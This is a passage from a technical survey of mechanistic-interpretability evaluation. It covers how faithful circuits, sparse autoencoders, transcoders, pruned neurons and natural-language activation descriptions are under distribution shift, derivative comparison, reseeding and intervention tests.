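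One-hot attention, by contrast, overstated how well the original model generalises. On deeply nested strings, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the highest score but spreads too much attention over others. One-hot attention removes this mistake, so the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. It had matched the original on all the other test sets, so matching under one kind of shift did not guarantee that it would match under others.

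Only part of the gap comes from a change in distribution. Long strings almost never share a bracket pattern, so nearly every new sample from the training distribution has an unseen one. On such samples, Friedman and colleagues got almost the same results as on long strings with unseen patterns. The strings with seen patterns were unusually short, with at most 30 symbols, while training strings could have up to 512. An ordinary random sample would therefore have revealed much of the problem. To separate the effect of pattern from that of length, the researchers also tested unseen patterns of at most 32 symbols, and found a gap there too.

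In the second task, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time by projection. They measured agreement only on characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. With one head's keys and queries reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on these words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unseen language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The gap was smaller for whitespace and keywords, perhaps because the model can predict these from nearby characters. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap.

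Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

### Choosing the new inputs

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is hard to interpret if the original model no longer behaves sensibly on them. Suppose the original normally scores its top token 4 points above the runner-up. If the replacement gets this difference wrong by 1 point, both models still choose the same token. But if the original is less confident on unfamiliar inputs and its lead falls to 0.5 points, the same error can change the replacement's top token. Agreement then drops even though the replacement's error hasn't grown. Researchers should therefore report the original's accuracy and confidence on each test set alongside agreement.

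Friedman and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment, on translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into actions, by choosing the original models that did best on the shifted inputs. They found no gap for new combinations with a familiar verb, where the original models were about 99% accurate, and a small but consistent gap for longer sequences, where they were about 60% accurate.

Testing only inputs that the original model gets right is too restrictive for some purposes, because people often want an explanation to predict the model's mistakes. In the code experiment, agreement was lower overall on inputs the original model got wrong, but the gap between Java and the other languages was generally smaller. Reporting separate agreement scores for right and wrong answers would preserve this information.

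It also helps to test inputs that differ from the validation data in one property but still have a known correct answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes tests that changed the language of a text, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Across eight such datasets, classifiers that used SAE features often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. This is evidence about how useful the features are, but it doesn't directly measure agreement with the original model.

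Researchers can also search for inputs on which an explanation fails. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this in 2024 and found that circuits generalised poorly to adversarial examples. A proof can replace the search when inputs are continuous numbers, such as pixel values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's for every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of the chosen examples. Proving this rules out failures under small changes, but not failures on inputs with an unfamiliar language or deeper nesting.

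### Sparse dictionaries on new data

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) used a simple grid design. It trained SAEs on different datasets and scored each one's reconstructions on the other datasets too, which shows how much a good score depends on the choice of text.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, looked for a geometric cause of failures on new text. They compared the 64 strongest directions in a dictionary with the 64 strongest directions in the model's activations. If $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ are the projections onto these two sets of directions, the gap is

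$$\|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$$

which is 0 for a perfect match and about 11.3 at most. For a GPT-2 transcoder, the gap on text like its training data was 5.89. The table gives the results on other text, together with the change in the model's loss when the transcoder replaced one MLP.

| New text | Geometric gap | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| More recent web pages | 6.17 | 0.028 |
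| Financial filings | 9.79 | 0.020 |
| Prompts that induce false statements | 9.97 | 0.047 |

The gap is much larger for financial filings than for web pages, but the change in loss is smaller. One reason may be that the transcoder has 24,576 features in a 768-dimensional space, so it can represent a lot outside its 64 strongest directions.

The GPT-2 SAE's gap rose by only 12% on financial filings, compared with 66% for the transcoder. This comparison is misleading as evidence that SAEs are more stable, because the SAE's gap started at 9.76 and could not have risen by more than 16%.

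Lim and colleagues then adapted the transcoder by refitting its decoder to about 2,000 activations from the new text. For the prompts that induce false statements, the change in loss fell from 0.047 to 0.001. Rotation alone closed the geometric gap completely but had a worse effect on the drop in output score from ablating the top 32 features, which fell from 0.74 to 0.44 as a share of the total.

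An adapted dictionary needs new tests. Each feature is active on the same inputs as before but now adds a different vector, and Lim and colleagues warn that its meaning and causal effects may have changed. The new text was also used for tuning, so testing whether the adapted dictionary generalises requires a different kind of text.

Reconstruction error can serve as a warning during use because measuring it requires no correct answers. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), researchers adjusted SAE features to improve an image classifier. On one set of bird photographs, the SAE's FVU was about 1.93, worse than always returning the mean activation, and the adjustments reduced accuracy by up to 5.84%.

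### Circuits on variants of one task

Circuit researchers usually test a circuit on more examples of the task they used to find it. Even on the same task, the worse circuit can get the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same search method. In one group of pairs that the score ranked wrongly, the higher-scoring circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on held-out data.

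Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. Because some variants might be harder than others, they compared the circuit's score on each related variant with the score of the circuit found on that variant. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the chance variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

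Across 136 pairs of task variants in three language models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven, so 100 of the 272 one-way tests failed. One task lists the contents of several boxes and asks what one of them contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, circuits for completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants.

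A circuit may fail to transfer because it was a poor account from the start, or because the original model uses a different mechanism for the new inputs. Searching for the circuit again on the new inputs can help distinguish these explanations. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers and measures the overlap between the old and new circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. But overlap alone is weak evidence. In the language models, the median overlap of connections was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded both ways. As described earlier, structurally different circuits can also be interchangeable.

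Building a circuit from more varied inputs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task. When Rai and colleagues searched on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But 98% of its connections came from the separate circuits for the two tasks, so it probably combined two mechanisms.

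### Whether faithfulness requires more than correct predictions

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but reading it as a single mechanism would be a mistake. Researchers disagree about whether such a mistake matters if the predictions are right. In the exchange about Lange and colleagues' CLT described earlier, the commenter cared only about wrong predictions on new inputs and didn't want to argue about the definition of faithfulness. One of the researchers thought faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since one model might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school.

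In the commenter's view, a test should cover the inputs that the model will meet in use and search them thoroughly for disagreements. Such a search should find inputs like (2, −1, 0, 0), which separates the two Boolean networks. If it finds no disagreements, there is no need to look inside the model. In the researcher's view, agreement on new inputs is necessary but does not show which mechanism the model uses. The next step would be an intervention, such as changing the running total after three additions and checking whether the final product changes by the same amount. A model that uses the school method has no such total.

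The first view is enough for someone who only needs to predict outputs and can test every relevant kind of input. Usually nobody can test them all, and knowing the mechanism then helps decide which inputs to try. The toy-transformer experimenter found the revealing sequences by studying the weights, and a datapoint feature like Olah's example would suggest testing inputs close to the memorised input. The mechanism also matters to anyone who plans to edit the model, as in the earlier example of deleting units from the two-step Boolean network.

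## Derivative and retraining tests on transcoders and neurons

Researchers can extend the test of inputs near a memorised one by calculating how a layer's output responds to an arbitrarily small change in its input, and checking whether the replacement responds in the same way. They can also retrain the replacement from a different random start and see which features come back. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran both tests on transcoders and compared the transcoders with a much simpler alternative, the original MLP's own neurons with all but the most active few set to zero.

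### Transcoders and pruned neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B made up a nearly perfect circuit for subject-verb agreement, about as small as the circuits they built from SAE features. This is a reason to reconsider single neurons, which had seemed so hard to interpret that researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders.

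In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, each neuron multiplies two quantities:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\cdot x)\,\big(w_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\cdot x\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to one input direction, $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ when $a_i$ is positive and $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$ when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features. To prune the layer, they keep the $k$ strongest activations on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero.

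Pruning alone worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned layers had an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction to the pruned output $y$:

$$\hat y = W y + b$$

With this correction, pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, but still a much higher FVU. The same pattern appeared in other models. Further corrections, such as a direct linear path from the layer's input, lowered the FVU without lowering the KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

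However, they trained the correction on KL as well as reconstruction, and they don't describe similar training for the transcoders. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from this extra training.

### Comparing derivatives

A layer's Jacobian at a token contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. For an MLP, it is a sum with one term per neuron, and for a transcoder, it is a sum with one term per active feature:

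$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i w_{\text{down}}^{(i)}\,(\nabla_x a_i)^{\top},\qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^{\top}$$

Here $w_{\text{down}}^{(i)}$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes, while $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $f$. To compare the two matrices, researchers treat each one as a long list of numbers and take the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(J_{\text{MLP}},J_{\text{TC}}) = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},J_{\text{TC}}\rangle}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}$$

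*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this score to measure whether a replacement responds to tiny changes the way the original layer does.

The score can reveal a difference that comparing outputs misses, as at the memorised point (1, 1, 1) in the absolute-value example. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian for these three inputs is the identity matrix. With the datapoint feature, every output depends equally on all three inputs, and every entry of the Jacobian is 1. The outputs match perfectly, but the cosine similarity of the Jacobians is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58.

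Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the score on 64 passages of web text. Because a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over features, they could also score groups of features separately. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, here 0.7, to the input and output directions of the same neuron. For a Gemma Scope transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they found:

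| Features included | Jacobian cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All others | about 0.05 |

The scores of the two groups don't add up to the whole transcoder's score, because adding features increases both the matrix's size and its overlap with the original. Here the remaining features added just enough overlap to offset the extra size. In late layers of all six Gemma Scope transcoders tested, the neuron features alone scored almost exactly the same as the whole transcoder.

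A score of 0.3 is better than it sounds, because a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most. If the original layer responded equally strongly in all 2,560 dimensions, no such transcoder could score above $\sqrt{50/2560}$, or 0.14. Real layers respond more strongly in some directions than in others, which raises the limit. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best possible score for a matrix of the same rank, and found that pruned neurons without any correction came fairly close to it. The transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons in late layers.

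That comparison favours neurons, since the pruned layer's Jacobian is made up of terms from the sum it has to match. The low score for the other features is harder to dismiss. They help reconstruct the layer's output but reproduce little of how that output changes with its input.

The Jacobian score can also disagree with both FVU and KL about which transcoder is best. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained four versions for the same layer, each with 32 active features per token:

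| Training method | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **0.195** | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Encoders start at neuron directions | 0.209 | 1.16 | **0.238** |
| Features active only when an assigned neuron is | 0.221 | **1.15** | 0.230 |
| Features pulled towards mixtures of four neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |

A different method scores best on each metric, although some of the differences are small. Scale may also matter, since Lindsey and colleagues found that the Jacobian score of transcoders appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. They proposed a different replacement in which each active unit applies a whole matrix to the input, so that its Jacobian can have a much higher rank. In what they describe as preliminary work, this replacement scored substantially better with the same number of active units.

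Derivatives still describe only how outputs depend on inputs. The two Boolean networks with different mechanisms give equal outputs for all inputs between −1 and 1, so their overall derivatives are also equal wherever they are defined inside that range. A derivative test on the whole networks could not distinguish them. Such a test does detect a replacement that is right at the tested points but wrong just beside them.

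### Training a transcoder to match the derivatives

Olah turned the comparison into a training objective. He argues that a layer's weights are a poor basis for comparing mechanisms, because one can reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer computes. The Jacobian is unaffected by such changes. Jacobian matching adds this penalty to the transcoder's loss:

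$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

For a layer with 2,560 inputs and outputs, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries per token, so computing it in full during training would be very expensive. Olah instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|(J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}})\,v\|_2^2 = \|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

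and automatic differentiation gives the products without building either matrix.

At the memorised point, the two Jacobians differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries, so the full penalty is 6. With $v=(1,-1,1)$, the difference between their products with $v$ is $(0,-2,0)$, which gives an estimate of 4. With $v=(1,1,1)$, the estimate is 12. Of the eight vectors with entries of 1 or −1, two give 12 and six give 4, for an average of 6.

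In the toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated. Olah also describes how a transcoder could match the Jacobian while keeping a sparsity penalty based on activity low, by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. A feature with an activity of 0.01 and a slope of 10 would add a lot to the Jacobian and almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. Training models to resist adversarial attacks can cause a similar problem, known as gradient masking. A sparsity penalty closer to counting active features reduces the advantage of these steep features, and Olah suggests that penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian might also help.

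Even without cheating, a perfect match may be the wrong goal. Suppose a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When only this concept is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for it and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles, where singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds in different directions. A transcoder that matched the nine small responses would copy side effects of the way the model stores concepts. Olah therefore favours a closer but not perfect match, though he doesn't specify how close.

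### Which features return under another seed

A random seed determines a transcoder's or SAE's starting weights. If training finds the features that a model uses, changing the seed should still produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features, and both saw the same data in the same order.

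An SAE's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs features across SAEs to maximize average similarity, running it separately on the encoders and decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features passed. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

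Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although the feature's similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

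Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to pairs of transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token:

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring under another seed | Neuron features | Both | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

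About nine in ten neuron features recurred in every row. Only about 1% of the other features in the largest dictionary did. Quadrupling the dictionary from 256,000 features added 1,600 recurring ones. The results were similar for two SAEs trained on the same MLP's output, where 83% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

These transcoders keep a fixed number of features active, but transcoders with learned thresholds (JumpReLU) gave a different result. With a dictionary of about 262,000 features, they had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four in five recurring features did not correspond to a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain this result, which contradicts their broader claim that only neuron features have a stable connection to the original layer, unless the recurrence comes from the training method.

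### How to read a stability score

The case for the retraining test comes from *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent features because a feature that appears in many runs is more likely to be a stable abstraction than an accident of one run. But recurrence alone does not show that a feature is faithful. Olah's datapoint feature results from repeated data and a sparsity penalty, which would be the same under every seed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also treats consistency as desirable but considers mechanistic faithfulness closer to what researchers want.

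Nor is a feature that fails to recur necessarily noise. Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional space for related concepts, and one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

These vectors are also perpendicular to each other and span the same space. But no vector in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any vector in the other, so none would count as shared.

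In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. The unstable features, which recurred in at most 5% of the other runs, together covered much the same subspaces from run to run. They also mattered less individually. Because unstable features are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still worsened reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing the stable features did.

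Stability also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at once and 56% with 128, but almost none with 256. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap in features between seeds, while larger dictionaries reduced it. They trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders with a fixed number of active features were trained on about 490 million tokens, so some of their unstable features might have become stable with more training.

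### Distance from the starting weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski also saved the starting weights of two transcoders with 262,000 features and compared them with the weights after 15,000 training steps. For neuron features, the median cosine similarity between a feature's final encoder direction and its random starting direction was close to zero. For the other features, the median was 0.48, and many had moved very little. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that were still active had turned well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

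This partly overlaps with the retraining test, because two runs start from unrelated random directions and features that stay near their starting points will differ between seeds. But it suggests that the instability arises because training leaves many encoders partly unfinished.

The starting point also affects the number of neuron features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions, the share that ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. In a comparison of this kind in the earlier table, the FVU changed only from 0.195 to 0.209. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to which of two very different sets of encoders a transcoder has learned.

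Even a replacement with the same architecture may not recover the original's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new MLPs to reproduce the output of layer 17 in Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. A new MLP of the same width had an FVU of 0.023, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it. An MLP an eighth as wide had an FVU of 0.152, similar to that of some transcoders in the study, and only 0.9% of the original neurons had a close match in it.

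### A probe that succeeds without the concept

Transcoders did better than neurons at detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 bigrams (two-word phrases such as "social security"). They trained a probe for each, a simple classifier that uses a few neurons or transcoder features to distinguish passages containing the full phrase from passages containing only one of its words. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a passage with the phrase above one without it.

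The mean AUC of 0.988 reported for neurons in Gemma 3 4B suggests that neurons represent bigrams almost perfectly, but the detailed results indicate that this figure is for probes with eight neurons. Probes with one neuron averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, while probes with one transcoder feature averaged between 0.96 and 0.99.

They then checked which text most strongly activated the best single neuron or feature for each phrase. The transcoder feature's strongest activation fell on the right bigram for 75.6% of the phrases, compared with close to 0% for the neuron's. A neuron could be slightly more active on "security" after "social" than elsewhere and still respond most strongly to something unrelated. A probe can use that slight difference to detect the phrase, but it would be wrong to label the neuron "social security".

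A high AUC was equally uninformative for some transcoders. In Qwen 3 4B, two types of transcoder had similar AUCs, but one type's features matched the bigram for 21.7% of phrases and the other's for only 2.6%.

### Neurons as the standard

The bigram result does not show whether the model itself uses a separate feature for each phrase, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether it does. They tested bigrams in the first six layers, while their strongest evidence for neuron features comes from late layers, so the two results could both hold, in different parts of a model.

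Defining faithful features by their similarity to single neurons also favors features that involve few neurons. A feature that combines four perpendicular neuron directions equally has a similarity of only 0.5 to each, so it can't qualify as a neuron feature however accurately it describes the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a possible example in Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt asking to translate the Russian word for "red", the active neurons also responded to words such as "transparent" or "teddy". Two transcoder features combined several of these neurons and responded specifically to "red".

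Their experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B raises a similar doubt. Earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same small set of directions. Of these, 63 had decoders closely aligned with neurons, and the other 24 were less aligned.

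| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| 24 less aligned features | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had no effect. But once the 63 were gone, removing the 24 as well caused a further drop of 45 percentage points. The less aligned features evidently carry information that matters when the others can't supply it.

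The study mostly examines per-layer transcoders for dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. (In a dense model, every token passes through the whole MLP.) In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to be less aligned with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski read this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but they did not ablate those features or test their derivatives.

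Their derivative tests are also first-order, so they cover only changes too small to switch a feature on or off. An intervention large enough to change "Texas" to "California" would activate features that contribute nothing to the Jacobian at the original input. A replacement could therefore match that Jacobian and still predict the wrong answer after the intervention.

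## Testing whether descriptions in words keep the meaning

A neuron can help a probe detect "social security" even if that label doesn't describe the neuron accurately. Researchers usually score a label by how well a second model can use it to predict a feature's activity. Newer methods translate a whole activation into sentences, which researchers score by whether the text answers questions correctly or lets another model rebuild the activation. All of these scores can be high even when the description is wrong.

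### Scoring a label by its predictions

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each label from text that strongly activated the neuron, then used the label to estimate the neuron's activity on each token of some passages. The score was the correlation between these estimates and the actual activity.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that this score used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Such a sample can easily miss that a label is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to "Saturday" and "Sunday", and its label is "days of the week". A thorough test might use 700 sentences that name a day, 100 for each day, and 300 that don't:

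| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits the sentence | 200 | 500 |
| Label doesn't fit | 10 | 290 |

Recall is the share of activating sentences that the label covers, here 200 of 210, or 95%. Precision is the share of sentences covered by the label that activate the neuron, here 200 of 700, or 29%. (Klotz and colleagues, in their work on image features, predicted the label from the feature, so their precision and recall are the other way round.)

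The ten-passage score would probably miss the 500 errors. The five strongest passages all mention a weekend day, so the label predicts them correctly. A random passage exposes the error only if it names a day from Monday to Friday. If 1% of passages do, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is $1-0.99^5$, or about 5%.

A label can also be too narrow. If "Saturday" produces the strongest activations, a labelling model that is given only those might choose "Saturday" as the label. The label's precision would be 100%, but its recall would be 100/210, or 48%. The five strongest passages wouldn't reveal this error either.

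To find out how common such errors are, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

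Among these neurons, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall. A strong correlation was unlikely because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, but a researcher still couldn't have used the scores to pick out the best labels. The recall test was also stricter than the original claim. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active at any value above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour.

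Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of the labels contained the words "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may be better for explanations that people need to rely on.

### Whether labelled neurons do what the label implies

Even a label with perfect precision and recall only predicts when a neuron is active. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers conceded this, since their score can't distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely correlates with it.

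Huang and colleagues therefore also used interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, giving them the values they have for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. For each concept, the researchers ranked the neurons in three ways: by the score of a matching GPT-4 label, by how well their activity correlated with the relevant words, and at random. They then swapped the values of the top-ranked neurons.

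On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though neurons with labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by correlation had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Some neurons therefore carried the concepts, but the labels failed to identify them. However, no intervention on a single neuron changed the output on any task, so a label for one neuron may be the wrong kind of explanation even when it fits.

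### Translating activations into sentences

Instead of labelling features one by one, a researcher can insert an activation into a second language model, called a verbalizer, and have it describe the activation. Some verbalizers need no training, while others, known as activation oracles, are trained to answer questions about activations.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to describe activations without any questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short passages $z$. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

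$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. After initial training on summaries written by Claude, the explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training of the two copies raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score measures whether the text is enough to identify the activation, which Šekrst and Geld distinguish from whether the text is true. In their example, an NLA describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words shifted the rebuilt vector.

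A better reconstruction can also come with a less useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 iterations and tested them during training. In one test, the model answered a maths problem immediately, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible technique for solving it. Another tested whether the description helped to date a passage from an old book. Both scores rose during the first 100 iterations and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to a human auditor with details more useful for reconstruction.

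### Descriptions that could come from the input alone

A verbalizer might also recover the input text from the activation and use that text to answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound. Such an answer can be correct, but researchers learn nothing about the model from it that they couldn't have learned by reading the prompt.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with a baseline that received no activations. Their task, taken from earlier studies, requires a verbalizer to name, for example, the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The baseline was the same language model, given the input and the question in plain text. They compared it with Patchscopes, which needs no training, and with latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the verbalizer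 on questions and answers.

| Average accuracy over six kinds of question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

They then trained a model to rebuild the input from Llama's activations, and another model answered the questions from the rebuilt text. On questions about currencies, this method matched LIT's accuracy of 0.79. On questions about athletes' sports, it reached at most 0.76, compared with 0.84 for LIT. Success on most of these questions is therefore no evidence that LIT does more than rebuild the text, though the results don't prove that it works this way.

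Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their evaluations. They expect that a language model given the full input would score well on all five of their main tests, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for questions that the text alone would not be enough to answer, and chose the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the document itself, for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen couldn't report from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate from the text alone, so this test would be far less informative for a model that strong.

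### Facts planted in the model

In a stricter test, researchers train the model on invented facts, give it a prompt that doesn't state them, and check whether the verbalizer can report them.

Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of imaginary people and then asked verbalizers about each person's country, favourite food and other attributes. In the first version of the biographies, the attributes fit the stereotypes suggested by the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third they invented both the names and the attributes.

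| Accuracy on country, Llama | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score of 0.72 fell almost to zero when names no longer revealed the country, which suggests that most of it did not come from knowledge read from the model. With the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the ones the model had learned.

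Li and colleagues also reversed the test, training the verbalizer, but not the model under study, on the invented facts. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but LIT's accuracy ranged from 0.12 for countries to 0.45 for foods. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the lowest scores may be little better than guessing. The higher ones suggest that the verbalizer was drawing on its own training.

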